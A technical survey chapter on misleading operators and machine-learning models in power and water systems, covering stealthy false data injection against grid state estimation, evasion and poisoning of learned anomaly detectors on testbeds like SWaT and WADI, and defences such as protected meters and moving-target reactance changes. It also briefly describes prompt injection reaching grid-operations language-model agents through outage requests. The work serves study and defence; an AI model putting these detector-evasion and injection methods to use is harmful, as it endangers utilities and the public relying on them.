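# Manipulating human decision-makers and machine-learning models in critical infrastructure

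## Control rooms, learned models and the ways to mislead them

Critical infrastructure is the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as power grids, waterworks, pipelines and transport networks. Most of their machinery is run by computers, which engineers call operational technology (OT), together with the associated controllers and networks, to distinguish them from the office IT that handles payroll and email. People in control rooms monitor the machinery. Machine-learning models, trained on past data, now handle some of the monitoring and a little of the decision-making.

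An adversary can cause a blackout or spoil a water supply without attacking the pumps or breakers directly, by feeding false information to the people or models that control them. Manipulation here means causing harm by misleading a person or model into a wrong decision. It differs from physical sabotage, which breaks equipment directly, and from software intrusion, which is unauthorised access to computers or controllers, whatever the intruder then does with it. The three can occur together, and a hostile campaign that combines such means, usually short of open war, is called a hybrid threat.

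This section distinguishes between attacks that mathematicians have proved possible, attacks that researchers have demonstrated in a laboratory, and attacks that have happened to working utilities. The evidence differs greatly between them. A proof establishes that an attack exists under stated assumptions, and an experiment shows that it worked on one model or one small test plant. An incident report records that something of the kind happened, but often leaves unclear how much the deception contributed.

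### One reading, from the tank to the control room and back

In a town's water tank, a sensor measures the depth and sends the number to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves and breakers. The PLC compares the number with a set point, the level that engineers want the tank to hold, and starts the pump if the water is too low. No person takes part in this first decision. NIST, the US standards institute, describes this arrangement of sensor, controller and actuator (here, the pump) as a control loop in its 2023 guide to OT security. Such loops repeat at intervals of milliseconds to minutes, too often for anyone to check each reading.

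The same number also goes to a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which gathers data from the tank and other sites over radio, telephone line or fibre and lets operators send commands from a distance. Its software makes a second decision when it compares each value with an acceptable range and raises an alarm if the value falls outside it. The number then appears on a human-machine interface (HMI), the screens through which operators see and command the process. An operator decides whether the readings make sense and whether to leave things alone, change the set point or run the pump by hand. Any command goes back through SCADA to the PLC and then to the pump. The number is also stored in a database called the historian, and a manager may use it months later to decide which pump to replace.

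Suppose the tank is nearly full, but the PLC receives a false reading that it is nearly empty. The PLC starts the pump and keeps it running until the tank overflows, even though every component has worked as designed. The operator may see the same false number on the HMI. Only an independent source, such as a flow meter, a second level sensor or a phone call from a neighbour, will show that the number is wrong.

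Cary and Cebul (2020), in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, describe an equivalent attack on a pipeline, in which false pressure readings lead the PLC to raise the real pressure beyond safe levels. They call this indirect manipulation, as distinct from direct manipulation, in which the attacker sends the harmful commands or rewrites the controller's logic. They add that a mechanical relief valve limits both kinds of attack, because it has no network connection and opens at its rated pressure whatever the PLC has received.

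### What learned models do today

A utility can install a learned model at each decision on that route. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US infrastructure security agency CISA with agencies from six other countries, maps the uses level by level. Predictive models typically work close to the process, from field devices up to site-wide supervision, while language models typically work on the business side, sometimes on data that staff have exported from the plant.

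Load forecasting, which predicts how much electricity customers will draw, is the oldest established use of learned models in grid operation. *AI in Grid Operations and Planning* (Zheng, 2025) reports that ISO New England, which runs the grid in the north-eastern United States, has used neural networks for this for more than twenty years. Its target for the average error is 1.8% from October to May and 2.6% in summer. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes newer tools that forecast the charge of the state's batteries and the demand of large flexible customers up to a week ahead. Operators schedule generation around these forecasts, so a wrong one matters even without tampering. The trade publication Verdict reported that during a heatwave on 22 May 2024, an older model at Hydro-Québec wrongly forecast the usual fall in demand,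 and an operator had to step in.

A surrogate model quickly approximates the result of a slow calculation. Most surrogate models are further from daily use. *AI for Transmission Operations and Planning* (Tuohy, 2025) describes a competition to speed up simulations of the cost of running a fleet of power plants. It also describes a neural network trained to imitate a state estimator, the software that computes the most likely state of a grid from many imperfect measurements. ERCOT lists a faster version of its own grid optimisation among potential applications.

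Other models advise operators. Texas RE (2026), the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, teaches a sequence in which a model makes a prediction from new data, an operator reviews it and a decision follows. That review can shrink, as it did at Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission operator. Its Optimizer tool began by recommending when to buy control energy, the reserve power that corrects imbalances between supply and demand, but operators were sceptical and hardly used it. Steiner recounts in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* that the company then turned it into an autopilot, which has been in live use since the first half of 2025. The autopilot selects and activates the energy by itself, and operators regularly check the results.

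California ISO also uses language models to help review requests to take power plants and lines out of service, of which it receives more than 700 a day. Khuhro (2026), in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports that language-model agents analyse more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, with human reviewers keeping the final say. Khuhro works for the vendor and may overstate the system's performance, but it is in production. Water utilities have adopted AI more slowly. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, a 2023 survey of 49 large US utilities, found that only 12 had used any AI, mostly in experiments or partial models. AWWA's *State of the Water Industry Report* (2026) still describes the sector as exploring AI cautiously.

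### How an anomaly detector works

The learned model that matters most to an attacker is often the anomaly detector, a program that raises an alarm when plant data depart from normal and so could reveal the attack. Some detectors run on the PLC itself, and others monitor the data that SCADA collects.

A common design has four steps. The model first predicts the next set of readings from the recent ones. Next the program subtracts the prediction from what the sensors report, and the difference is the residual. It then condenses the residuals into a single score, and finally it compares the score with a threshold:

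- residual: r = y − ŷ, where y is the measurement and ŷ the prediction
- score: s = g(r), where g may average or smooth the residuals over time
- alarm if s > τ, where τ is the threshold

Suppose the town's tank has a floor area of 20 square metres, the pump delivers 60 cubic metres an hour and customers draw 40. The level should rise by one metre an hour. If the sensor reports no change after an hour, the residual is minus one metre, and a detector with a sensible threshold raises an alarm. A failed sensor, a burst pipe or a falsified reading could each produce this residual.

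The threshold depends on a record of normal operation, and normal operation changes. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) examined five published detectors on recordings from SWaT, a research water-treatment plant. They scored each residual by how unusual it was, given how much the readings ordinarily vary and how they move together, and set the threshold so that only 1% of the normal training data exceeded it. In the later recording, scores from four of the detectors exceeded the threshold during 78 to 80% of the moments when nothing was wrong, and scores from the fifth did so during 1.3% of them.

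A detector that has drifted can be retrained on recent data, but it may then learn to treat an attack in progress as normal. Shi and colleagues measured how well detectors distinguish attacks from normal operation by the probability that a random moment under attack scores higher than a random normal one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Updating the detector that had drifted least cut that probability from 0.887 to 0.518. Across fifteen pairs of detector and dataset, updating every detector raised the average only from 0.751 to 0.759, while updating only where a drift check indicated a need raised it to 0.809.

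### Small changes to the input

An attacker can also make a model fail by choosing its input carefully. Let x be the input to a model f, for example the latest readings of fifty sensors. An adversarial perturbation is a small change d, no larger than some bound ε, that makes f(x + d) differ from f(x) in a way that suits the attacker. For example, it might change the model's output from "attack" to "normal", or its forecast from high demand to low demand. Researchers developed this idea mainly on images, where the attacker can change any pixel and the bound keeps the change invisible to people.

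Plant data are less accommodating. Li, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *ConAML*, illustrate the difference with three electricity meters, one on a wire that splits in two and one on each branch. The current that flows in must flow out, so the readings obey m₁ = m₂ + m₃. Falsified readings that break this sum will fail a routine check for bad data before they reach any learned model. The changes must therefore obey the same law:

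d₁ = d₂ + d₃

An attacker who controls all three meters can change the readings in many ways without being detected. One who controls only the first two must set d₃ to zero and change both readings by the same amount. One who controls only the first meter can't make a change larger than the instruments' ordinary noise without being detected. With many sensors and linear laws, the readings satisfy Ax = b, and the attacker needs a d that satisfies Ad = 0 and is zero for every sensor the attacker doesn't control. Li and colleagues add that the attacker usually can't read those other sensors and must finish the calculation before the next sample is due.

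Sensor readings are also related over time. Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, note that an attacker who hides a changing water level by reporting a constant one still sets off an alarm, because the constant level doesn't fit the readings from the rest of the plant. Whether a person could see the change matters little here, because people have no clear idea how a table of pressures should look. Zizzo and colleagues instead limit the number of sensors that the attacker may falsify.

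The attacker's knowledge matters as much. A white-box attacker knows the target model fully, a grey-box attacker knows it partly, and a black-box attacker knows only its inputs and outputs. Zizzo and colleagues assume an attacker with full knowledge of the detector and an accurate model of the plant's physics. Li and colleagues assume one who has no access to the model but has similar historical data from which to build a substitute. An attack that succeeds under the first assumption shows what a very well-informed insider might do, but it is much weaker evidence of what a stranger who has just broken into the network could do.

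All of this is evasion, which means altering a model's inputs during use so that it errs. In poisoning, the attacker alters the data from which the model learns, and the error appears later. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, separates the two by whether the attack comes before or after deployment. In a plant this distinction can blur, because a detector that keeps relearning from recent readings is in training and in use at the same time. NIST also warns that the widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs like those for some ciphers, so most defences are relied on because they seem to work.

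### Whom to mislead, and by what route

Manipulation may target an operator, a manager or public official, the public, or a model. The table groups the ways of manipulating them.

| Channel | What the adversary falsifies or plants | Who or what decides wrongly | Does it need a software intrusion first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant data | Readings on their way to a controller, screen or model | PLC, operator, state estimator, detector | Usually; physical tampering with a sensor is an exception |
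| Messages | Calls, emails, forged documents, public posts | Operator, manager, official, public | No, though a stolen account makes them more convincing |
| Training data | The records from which a model learns | The model, at a later date | Usually for the plant's own records; not always for data from outside |
| Text for a language model | Instructions inside a document, request or log entry | The model, and anyone who relies on its answer | Often not, if outsiders can submit the text |

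Falsifying plant data is the longest-recognised technique. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, has an entry, *Manipulation of View* (2020), on falsifying what operators see of the process. It warns that deceived operators may issue commands that cause faults or catastrophic failures, and that inaccurate data in business systems can mislead managers. One of its two examples is Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges and replayed process input to hide what it was doing. The other is Industroyer, malware for attacking power grids, which sent status messages that misled operators about their protective relays. The entry recommends authenticating control messages, checking data through a separate channel, and keeping protected backups.

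An attacker at this point can also shut down the operators' screens. Cary and Cebul compare this with showing false data. Dead screens make it obvious that something is wrong, so the damage has to follow quickly. False data gives the attacker more time, but the display must also respond plausibly when an operator issues a command. Cary and Cebul also suggest that an attacker could provoke false alarms until the staff stop taking alarms seriously. Detectors can have this effect without an attacker. CISA lists alarm errors among the ordinary risks of AI in a plant because they distract operators and add to their mental load.

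The other channels have less to do with the control loop. An information operation is an organised effort to change decisions by spreading true, false or misleading messages. Someone can spread a rumour that the tap water is poisoned, for example, without any access to the water works. Prompt injection, which means planting text that a language model reads and follows as an instruction, may also be possible without such access. Agents like those at California ISO read requests from the owners of plants and lines, so a hostile instruction in a request would reach them through the normal process.

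How much manipulation adds to an attack depends partly on whether it requires an intrusion. Someone who can alter a plant's readings can sometimes also send it harmful commands, in which case the false readings mainly delay the response. Deception adds more for an attacker who controls a few sensors but no pump or breaker, or who has only a telephone, because the operator or the model must then issue the harmful command.

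## Mathematical results on false measurements that pass the checks

Research on attackers who control sensors but no switches has examined electricity transmission grids most closely. A control centre's readings are never perfect, because meters drift or fail and messages arrive late. Its state estimator therefore calculates the state of the grid that best fits all the readings, and a check flags readings that fit badly. Engineers designed this check to catch accidental faults. In 2009 three computer scientists proved that an attacker who knows the grid and controls the right meters can get errors of any size past it.

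### The estimator and its check

Let z be the list of m meter readings, x the n unknown quantities that describe the state of the grid, and e the meters' errors. In the linear version of the problem, every reading is a weighted sum of the unknowns plus an error:

z = Hx + e

The matrix H has one row for each meter and one column for each unknown. Its entries depend on which buses (junctions where lines, generators or customers connect) are linked by lines and on the lines' electrical properties. The unknowns are usually voltage angles, which describe how far the alternating voltage at each bus runs ahead of or behind the voltage at a reference point. A grid has more meters than unknowns, which makes it possible to check the measurements.

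The usual estimate is the least-squares one, which minimises the weighted sum of the squared gaps between the readings and the model:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W gives accurate meters more weight than poor ones. The check works like the anomaly detectors described earlier, except that the expected readings come from the physics of the grid instead of a trained model. It raises an alarm if the length ‖r‖ of the residual r = z − Hx̂ exceeds a threshold τ. If the meter errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, ‖r‖² follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom. Engineers can then set τ for the false-alarm rate they will tolerate.

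Suppose two lines carry 40 and 60 units of power into a junction and a third carries the total away. The unknowns are the two incoming flows, and three equally accurate meters read 40, 60 and 100.

| Readings | Meters altered | Estimated flows and total | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 60, 100 | None | 40, 60, 100 | 0 |
| 52, 60, 100 | First | 48, 56, 104 | 6.9 |
| 52, 60, 112 | First and total | 52, 60, 112 | 0 |
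| 52, 48, 100 | First and second | 52, 48, 100 | 0 |

An attacker who raises only the first reading by 12 creates a mismatch, because 52 and 60 don't add up to 100. Least squares spreads the mismatch evenly over the three meters, so each reading ends up 4 away from its estimate and the residual has length √48, or about 6.9. With meter errors of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is 1.96, so the check can easily catch the change. If the attacker also raises the total reading by 12, the readings add up again and the residual is zero, although the first line still carries 40.

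### False readings that leave the residual unchanged

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved the general result. False data injection means altering measurements so that an estimator or controller reaches a wrong result. Suppose the attacker adds a list of numbers a to the readings. If a = Hc for some c, the estimate shifts by exactly c and the residual stays the same. The proof takes two lines:

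new estimate: (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

new residual: (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

If the unaltered readings would have passed, the false ones pass too, and the numbers in c can be as large as the attacker likes. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold that flags the false readings would also flag the unaltered ones. In the example, c is (12, 0) and Hc is (12, 0, 12), which gives the third row of the table.

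Dán and Sandberg explain in *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators in Power Systems* that the false readings pass the check because they describe a state the grid could physically be in, and the check flags only readings that are too far from any possible state. They add that power engineers had long known residuals miss certain errors. The 2009 paper considered an adversary who produces such errors on purpose.

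The attacker can also add a small error of any other form, as long as the residual stays under the threshold. In the example, changing one meter's reading by d leaves a residual of d/√3, so a change of up to about 3.4 would pass if the readings were otherwise exact. In a longer version of their paper under the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) show how an attacker can use this tolerance to enlarge the error, or to inject one where the exact attack is impossible.

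### Which meters to protect

An attacker who controls only some of the meters needs a c for which Hc is zero at all the others. The 2011 version proves that such a c always exists if the attacker controls any set of more than m − n meters. In the example, m − n is 1, so controlling any two of the three meters is enough.

On a large grid, an attacker who can choose which meters to compromise needs far fewer than that. Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on the IEEE test systems, which are standard model grids. The largest had 300 buses and 1,122 meters, so the guarantee would require more than 800 meters. But in most cases the attacker needed only 10 to put a chosen error into one unknown, because a change in the voltage angle at one bus affects only the readings at that bus and its neighbours.

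The rule for the defender follows from the same equation. Call a meter protected if the attacker can't alter its reading, for example because the meter authenticates its messages, and let H_P be the rows of H that belong to protected meters. An attack of the form Hc is possible only if

H_P c = 0 for some c other than zero.

If H_P has rank n, no such c exists. The defender therefore has to protect at least n meters, chosen so that their readings alone determine the whole state. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* calls these basic measurements and shows that protecting a set of them is necessary and sufficient to detect the attacks. In the example, if only the total is protected, the attacker needs only c₁ + c₂ = 0 and can add 12 to one flow and take 12 from the other, so the readings 52, 48 and 100 pass. Protecting the second meter as well forces c₂, and therefore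 c₁, to be zero, so the only errors that pass are those within the noise tolerance.

The rule is expensive to follow because n is close to the number of buses. Dán and Sandberg point out that attacks and protection can be counted in substations instead of meters. An attacker inside a substation, or on its communication link, may be able to alter all its readings at once, and one protective device may secure them all. Complete protection then takes far fewer devices than n, but every unprotected substation must have a protected neighbour, or an attacker can shift its angle undetected. This condition isn't always enough, so they start with a set of protected substations that meets it and add devices until no attack remains. For a utility that can't afford complete protection, they place devices to raise the minimum number of meters or substations an attacker must compromise.

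The readings 52, 48 and 100 are also a miniature load redistribution attack, in which the attacker moves reported demand from one place to another without changing the total. A control centre that compares total demand with total generation will not notice the change, and may schedule power plants for demand in the wrong places, overloading a line that appears to have spare capacity. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) tested a crude version on the 300-bus system. This version changed the reported power at the buses but not the readings on the lines, and a test of the largest individual residual caught it every time. To go undetected, the false data must therefore match the line readings to the invented demand as well as keep the total balanced.

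### What the attacker has to know

To construct Hc, an attacker has to know the relevant part of H, and Liu and colleagues consider this a strong requirement. H changes whenever a line goes out for maintenance or equipment fails, and the current version is normally available only in the control centre. Many of the meters are also inside guarded substations.

An attacker may not need to know the whole matrix H. Margossian, Sayed and colleagues (2019), in *Partial grid false data injection attacks against state estimation*, proved that knowing one section of a grid can be enough for an undetectable attack, and illustrated this on the IEEE 14-bus system. Keeping H secret is therefore a weaker defense, but the attacker still needs accurate knowledge of that section and control of the right meters in it.

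Real power flow is also not linear. The power on a line depends on the sine of the angle difference between its ends, and the linear model replaces the sine with the angle itself. The error is about 0.1% at 5 degrees and nearly 5% at 30 degrees. Many control centres use the full alternating-current (AC) equations, z = h(x) + e. An exactly hidden attack then has the form

a = h(x + c) − h(x)

so the attacker has to know the present state x as well as the grid. One who uses Hc anyway leaves a trace that grows with the size of the error. Islam and colleagues derive a limit on that trace:

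√J′ ≤ √J + B + (L/2)‖Δx‖²

J and J′ are the squared weighted residuals before and after the attack, and Δx is the intended shift in the state. B accounts for errors in the attacker's model of the grid and for protected meters, whose readings do not shift with the others. L measures how quickly the linear approximation changes with the state. The attack is guaranteed to pass the residual test if the right-hand side is below the threshold, expressed on the same scale, and the estimator finds the best fit. Doubling the shift quadruples the last term, so large shifts are harder to hide on a real grid than the linear theorem suggests. A large shift may also prevent the estimator from reaching an answer, which would alert the operators.

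### Changing the grid to outdate the attacker's model

In moving-target defence, an operator counters an attack that depends on H by changing H. Some transmission lines carry D-FACTS devices, which adjust the line's reactance (its opposition to alternating current). Utilities use them mainly to steer power, but every adjustment also alters the relation between the readings.

If two parallel lines have reactances of 1 and 2, power divides between them in inverse proportion, so a flow of 90 splits into 60 and 30. An attacker who knows the reactances can add 12 and 6 to the readings, which preserves the ratio and leaves no residual. If the operator has secretly doubled the first line's reactance, the true flows become 45 and 45, and the same attack produces readings of 57 and 51. The residual then has length 4.2, above the threshold of 1.96. But if the operator has raised the reactance by only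 10%, the attack leaves a residual of about 0.5 and passes the check.

Real adjustments are closer to 10%. They range from −12.7% to +11.5% in the case study of *Quantum-Assisted D-FACTS Scheduling for Moving Target Defense under Switching Limits* (2026), which schedules 16 devices on a modified 118-bus system against load redistribution attacks that falsify demand by up to 20%. The study scored its schedules only on attack sequences that it had also used to fit them, so it provides no evidence about how they perform against unfamiliar attacks.

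Small adjustments must be coordinated across many lines, and they can raise costs by forcing the operator to run more expensive power plants. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion*, therefore score each plan by how much it makes an outdated attack stand out, minus a multiple of the extra generating cost. They cite earlier analysis suggesting that hourly changes may be frequent enough, given how long an attacker needs to learn the new relations.

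Xiao and Weng are mainly concerned that a method that always gives the same plan for the same conditions will reuse it on similar days, so an attacker who watches for long enough can learn the pattern. They train a generative model to propose many good plans for each situation, so that operators can vary their choice and avoid devices already in use for other work. On the 118-bus and 300-bus systems, the model produced workable plans about as reliably as conventional optimisation and about ten times faster. The defence still requires the devices, and an attacker who obtains the new settings from inside the control centre can recalculate the attack.

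### False data from generative models

Several papers from 2026 assume an attacker who has only recorded readings and does not know H. In the linear model, untampered readings lie close to the set of vectors of the form Hx, so the attacker can estimate that set from a long enough record without knowing any line's reactance. One way to do this is to train a generative model, which learns to produce new data resembling the recorded readings.

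Razzaque and Hira (2026), in *GenAI-FDIA*, compared twenty of these models. On a linear version of the 14-bus system, at least 86.6% of each model's false data passed the residual test. A neural-network detector trained on normal sequences caught all the false data from nineteen of the models and about 93% from the other. On an AC version of the same grid, all the false data passed the residual test, and the best models also got 93.5% of theirs past the neural network. The detector's success on the linear version is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work elsewhere.

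Razzaque and Hira also varied how much of H the generator received. The false data was generally further from real data when the generator received more of H. On the 30-bus system, the distance for one model rose from 9.3 with none of H to 351.5 with all of it. These measurements don't support their conclusion that limiting the attacker's knowledge makes the attacks less stealthy, and they don't establish how much limited knowledge of the grid hinders an attacker.

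Islam and colleagues simulated a year of operation on the 300-bus system, using hourly demand from the American grid operator PJM, with sensors at 87 buses. The attacker could read and alter the sensors at 9, 26, 52 or all 87 of these buses, but had no map of the grid and no access to the detectors. Averaged over the four cases, 83% of the attacks passed a chi-square residual test and 84% passed ten learned detectors, even though these had been trained on examples of the attack. The learned detectors' thresholds were set to target a false-alarm rate of 5%. The strongest detector, which also checked the readings against the AC equations, still missed 74%. With access to sensors at only nine buses, the attacker evaded the learned detectors 82% of the time.

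The success of other attacks in the same tests depended heavily on how much access the attacker had. One generator produces a complete new set of readings instead of adjusting the real ones. Its readings passed the chi-square test 96% of the time when the attacker controlled every sensor, but never when the attacker controlled only some of them, because the false readings were inconsistent with the real ones from the other sensors.

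False readings can also contain too little noise. In *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) studied three generators that replace all the telemetry, on AC versions of the 14-bus and 118-bus systems. A model trained to minimise squared error tends to output the average of the readings that fit its input. Averaging removes the random noise of real meters, which makes the residual unusually small. The standard test raises an alarm only for large residuals and caught at most 5% of these attacks. A test that also raised an alarm for very small residuals caught up to 99%, with a similar rate of false alarms.

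This improvement is easy to add, since control centres already calculate the residual. It does not protect against the original 2009 attack, which adds Hc to real readings and so keeps their noise. Liu, Wu and Liu also do not consider attackers who know about the new test and could try to put realistic noise back.

### Attacks on a chain of models

A state estimate usually feeds programs that look for dangerous faults and schedule power plants, and an error in it does harm only if it survives each step. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) studies how an attacker should act when several models feed a sequence of decisions. The paper, dated November 2026, is work in progress, and its example is a simplified self-driving car.

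The car is always in one of six states: stopped, accelerating, keeping its lane, decelerating, passing or parking. Different models guide it in each state. The attacker wants it to stop and can try to trick the current models into a chosen action, which succeeds with probability α. If the attempt fails, the car does what it would have done anyway. The chance of moving from state s to state s′ when the attacker aims for action a is therefore

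α · [1 if a leads to s′, otherwise 0] + (1 − α) · P(s′ | s)

where P describes the car's ordinary behaviour. Together with a reward for reaching the target, and a discount that makes early success worth more, this defines a Markov decision process: a problem of choosing actions in sequence when their results are partly random. Standard methods solve it. The solution is a policy, which gives the best action to aim for in every state.

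Suppose the car is keeping its lane, and the attacker can push it equally easily towards decelerating or parking. From decelerating, each attempt to make it stop succeeds with probability 0.8, and from parking with probability 0.2. Assume that a failed attempt leaves the car where it is, and that each step of delay reduces the value of success by a tenth. Decelerating is then worth 0.88 to the attacker and parking 0.64, so the attacker should aim for decelerating. The models that keep the car in its lane have no bearing on this choice. The weakest model further along the chain decides where to press. (One sentence in the paper has the attacker favour the smaller α, which conflicts with its definition as the probability of success.)

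How much the attacker has to fake also depends on how the car usually responds to obstacles. A single imaginary obstacle may be enough if the car tends to brake, but if it tends to drive around obstacles, the attacker has to fake a blockage across several lanes.

The calculation assumes that the attacker knows the whole sequence of states and the chance of success in each. It also assumes that a failed attempt has no effect, whereas a real failure might push the car into some third action. Choi and colleagues report no attack on a real vehicle and don't apply the method to a grid. Their work implies that a defender who tests each model separately can miss the route an attacker would take through all of them.

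### What a proof can settle

The 2009 theorem shows that, under the linear model, no test that uses only the residuals can distinguish an added Hc from a real change in the grid, whatever threshold engineers choose. A remedy must use something else, such as protected meters, a secret change to H, or a forecast that makes the reported state look unlikely. A utility can also use the rank condition to determine what complete protection would require, which no number of failed laboratory attacks could establish.

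Whether an attacker could meet the theorem's conditions on a particular grid depends on that grid's locks, networks and staff. Liu and colleagues note in the 2011 version that the resulting harm would depend on how the control centre uses the estimate, and that experienced operators may notice something odd. The recent simulations don't measure that harm either. Islam and colleagues found in their tests that the errors in estimated demand at individual buses added up to an average of 4.1 gigawatts, or 22% of total demand. They did not simulate how the grid would then have scheduled its power plants, so their results don't show whether any line would have overloaded.

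## Testbed experiments on learned detectors and forecasters

A state estimator checks its readings against equations that engineers wrote, so mathematicians can prove which false readings will pass. A learned detector infers what is normal from recordings, and nobody can list in advance everything it will accept, so researchers attack it and count how often it raises the alarm. Many of these experiments involve water systems, largely because a university in Singapore built two small water plants, attacked them and shared the recordings.

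### The plants and the scores

The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, purifies water in six stages, each with its own PLC. Its best-known dataset contains 51 sensor and actuator values per second from seven days of normal operation and four days during which researchers carried out 36 attacks. Each attack had a physical aim, such as overflowing a tank by falsely reporting a low level. The university's other plant, WADI, distributes water to consumer tanks, where demand changes from hour to hour. BATADAL is a simulated water network with seven tanks and nine PLCs, created for a detection contest held in 2016 and 2017.

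Simulated data are easier to work with than recordings from physical testbeds. Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, compared how each signal behaved in the training and test recordings. In the simulated BATADAL dataset, all but one of the 43 signals behaved much the same in both, but many of the signals from the SWaT testbed had shifted. The WADI testbed also had faulty and noisy sensors. The researchers then tested an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the readings and tries to rebuild them, so that a large error suggests something abnormal. They measured its performance by F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that are real) and is low if either is low. The autoencoder scored 0.92 on BATADAL, 0.84 on SWaT and 0.75 on WADI.

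Most experiments measure an attack's success by how far it lowers recall, the share of real attacks that the detector flags. They usually count moments in time instead of whole attacks, so a recall of 0.60 may mean that the detector caught every attack but was late each time. Recall also ignores false alarms, so a detector that raised the alarm constantly would score 1. Nor does recall measure an attack's physical effect. False readings that an attacker has altered to evade the detector may no longer cause a tank to overflow, and fewer experiments check for this.

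### Hiding an attack from the detector alone

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) assumes an attacker who has already disturbed the process, for example by switching a pump. The attacker also alters readings on their way from the PLCs to the SCADA system, which passes them to the detector.

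They compared three ways of hiding the disturbance. A replay attack sends readings recorded at the same hour on an earlier, normal day. A white-box attacker can consult a copy of the detector and keeps adjusting the most suspicious reading within its normal range until the detector accepts the whole set. A black-box attacker has never seen the detector but uses recorded normal traffic to train an autoencoder that turns abnormal readings into normal-looking ones. The table gives the detector's recall in each case.

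| Sensors the attacker can alter | Method | Recall on BATADAL | Recall on WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| All | Replay | 0 | 0.07 |
| All | White-box | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| All | Black-box | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Those of one PLC | Replay | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Those of one PLC | White-box | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Those of one PLC | Black-box | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Those of one PLC, and can read no others | Black-box | 0.39 | 0.45 |

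Replay works very well for an attacker who controls every sensor. If the attacker controls only some sensors, replay can backfire because their old readings disagree with live readings from the rest. In a separate BATADAL test with hand-picked sets of sensors, replay triggered more alarms than no concealment until it covered about 40 of the 43 signals. The other two methods make the false readings consistent with the live ones. On WADI, the white-box attacker could reduce the detector's recall to 0.12 by altering only 4 of 82 signals.

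With only sixteen hours of normal traffic from WADI, about 5% of the recording, the black-box attacker cut recall to 0.24. The method also worked on BATADAL against two detectors built on other kinds of neural network, although the attacker had not tailored it to either.

Erba and colleagues then tried both methods on WADI while it was running. The detector caught four of five unconcealed disturbances, which lasted from 1 to 22 minutes, but none when either method concealed them. The black-box attacker produced each set of false readings in about 5 milliseconds, fast enough for a detector that received a new set every 10 seconds. This was the easiest case for the attacker, who could alter every sensor's readings, and the researchers simulated the alteration instead of breaking into the network.

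Because the false readings went only to the detector, hiding the attack could not weaken its effect on the water. But the attacker needed access to two places, one to disturb the process and one to falsify the detector's readings.

### When the controller receives the same false reading

By contrast, an attacker who has replaced a single level sensor sends the same false reading to both the PLC and the detector. In the example of the town's tank, the water is two metres below the level at which the PLC stops the pump, and it rises by one metre an hour while the pump runs. The attacker could make the tank overflow by reporting a level that never changes, but the detector would raise an alarm.

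If the detector tolerates an error of 0.1 metres an hour, the attacker can report a rise of 0.9 metres an hour without being detected. The reported level reaches the stopping point after 2 hours and 13 minutes, and the PLC stops the pump with the real level only 22 centimetres too high. An attacker might widen the gap over several cycles of filling and emptying, unless a second level sensor exposed it.

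Kravchik and Shabtai tested this arrangement on SWaT recordings. They took 18 attacks that relied on false sensor readings, gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector, and searched for altered readings that would evade it. In one attack, a false high level was meant to make the PLC drain a tank too far. When the detector modelled only that level sensor, the search found readings that kept the false level high without raising an alarm. Adding one related signal to the detector's model made the search move the false level back towards its expected value, so the tank would no longer have run low.

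The other attacks were at least as hard to hide. In some, the search failed even against a detector that modelled a single signal. It always failed when the researchers allowed only small changes to the readings.

They argue that their arrangement is also more realistic, because sensors are often spread over a large area where an attacker can reach them, while the PLC and its link to the SCADA system may be in a guarded building. But all their evidence comes from recordings. They inferred the physical effect of the altered attacks from the readings instead of running the attacks on the plant. A better search might also have succeeded where theirs failed.

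### Poisoning a detector that keeps learning

An attacker can avoid this conflict by poisoning the detector's training data. Once the detector has learned to accept the false level, the attacker does not have to bring it closer to the true one. When engineers retrain a drifting detector on recent data, some of that data may come from a sensor that the attacker controls. Before each retraining, the attacker moves that sensor's readings a little further from the truth. Each step has to be small enough to avoid an alarm, because the detector learns only from data that did not raise one.

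Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, found that an autoencoder trained on SWaT data resisted poisoning for all ten attacks they tried. Poisoning worked only for a small set of attack types and sizes. Later that year, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, reported that poisoning succeeded for most of seven SWaT attacks.

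In the later study, the attacker controlled one sensor and knew everything about the detector, including when it would retrain. The simpler of two methods moved the readings towards the planned attack in the largest steps that the detector tolerated. It succeeded with all seven attacks when the detector examined two consecutive readings at a time, and with six when the detector examined 10, 20 or 30. The other method worked backwards through the detector's training to calculate the most useful change. It succeeded with six attacks when the detector examined two readings at a time, and with four when the detector examined 30.

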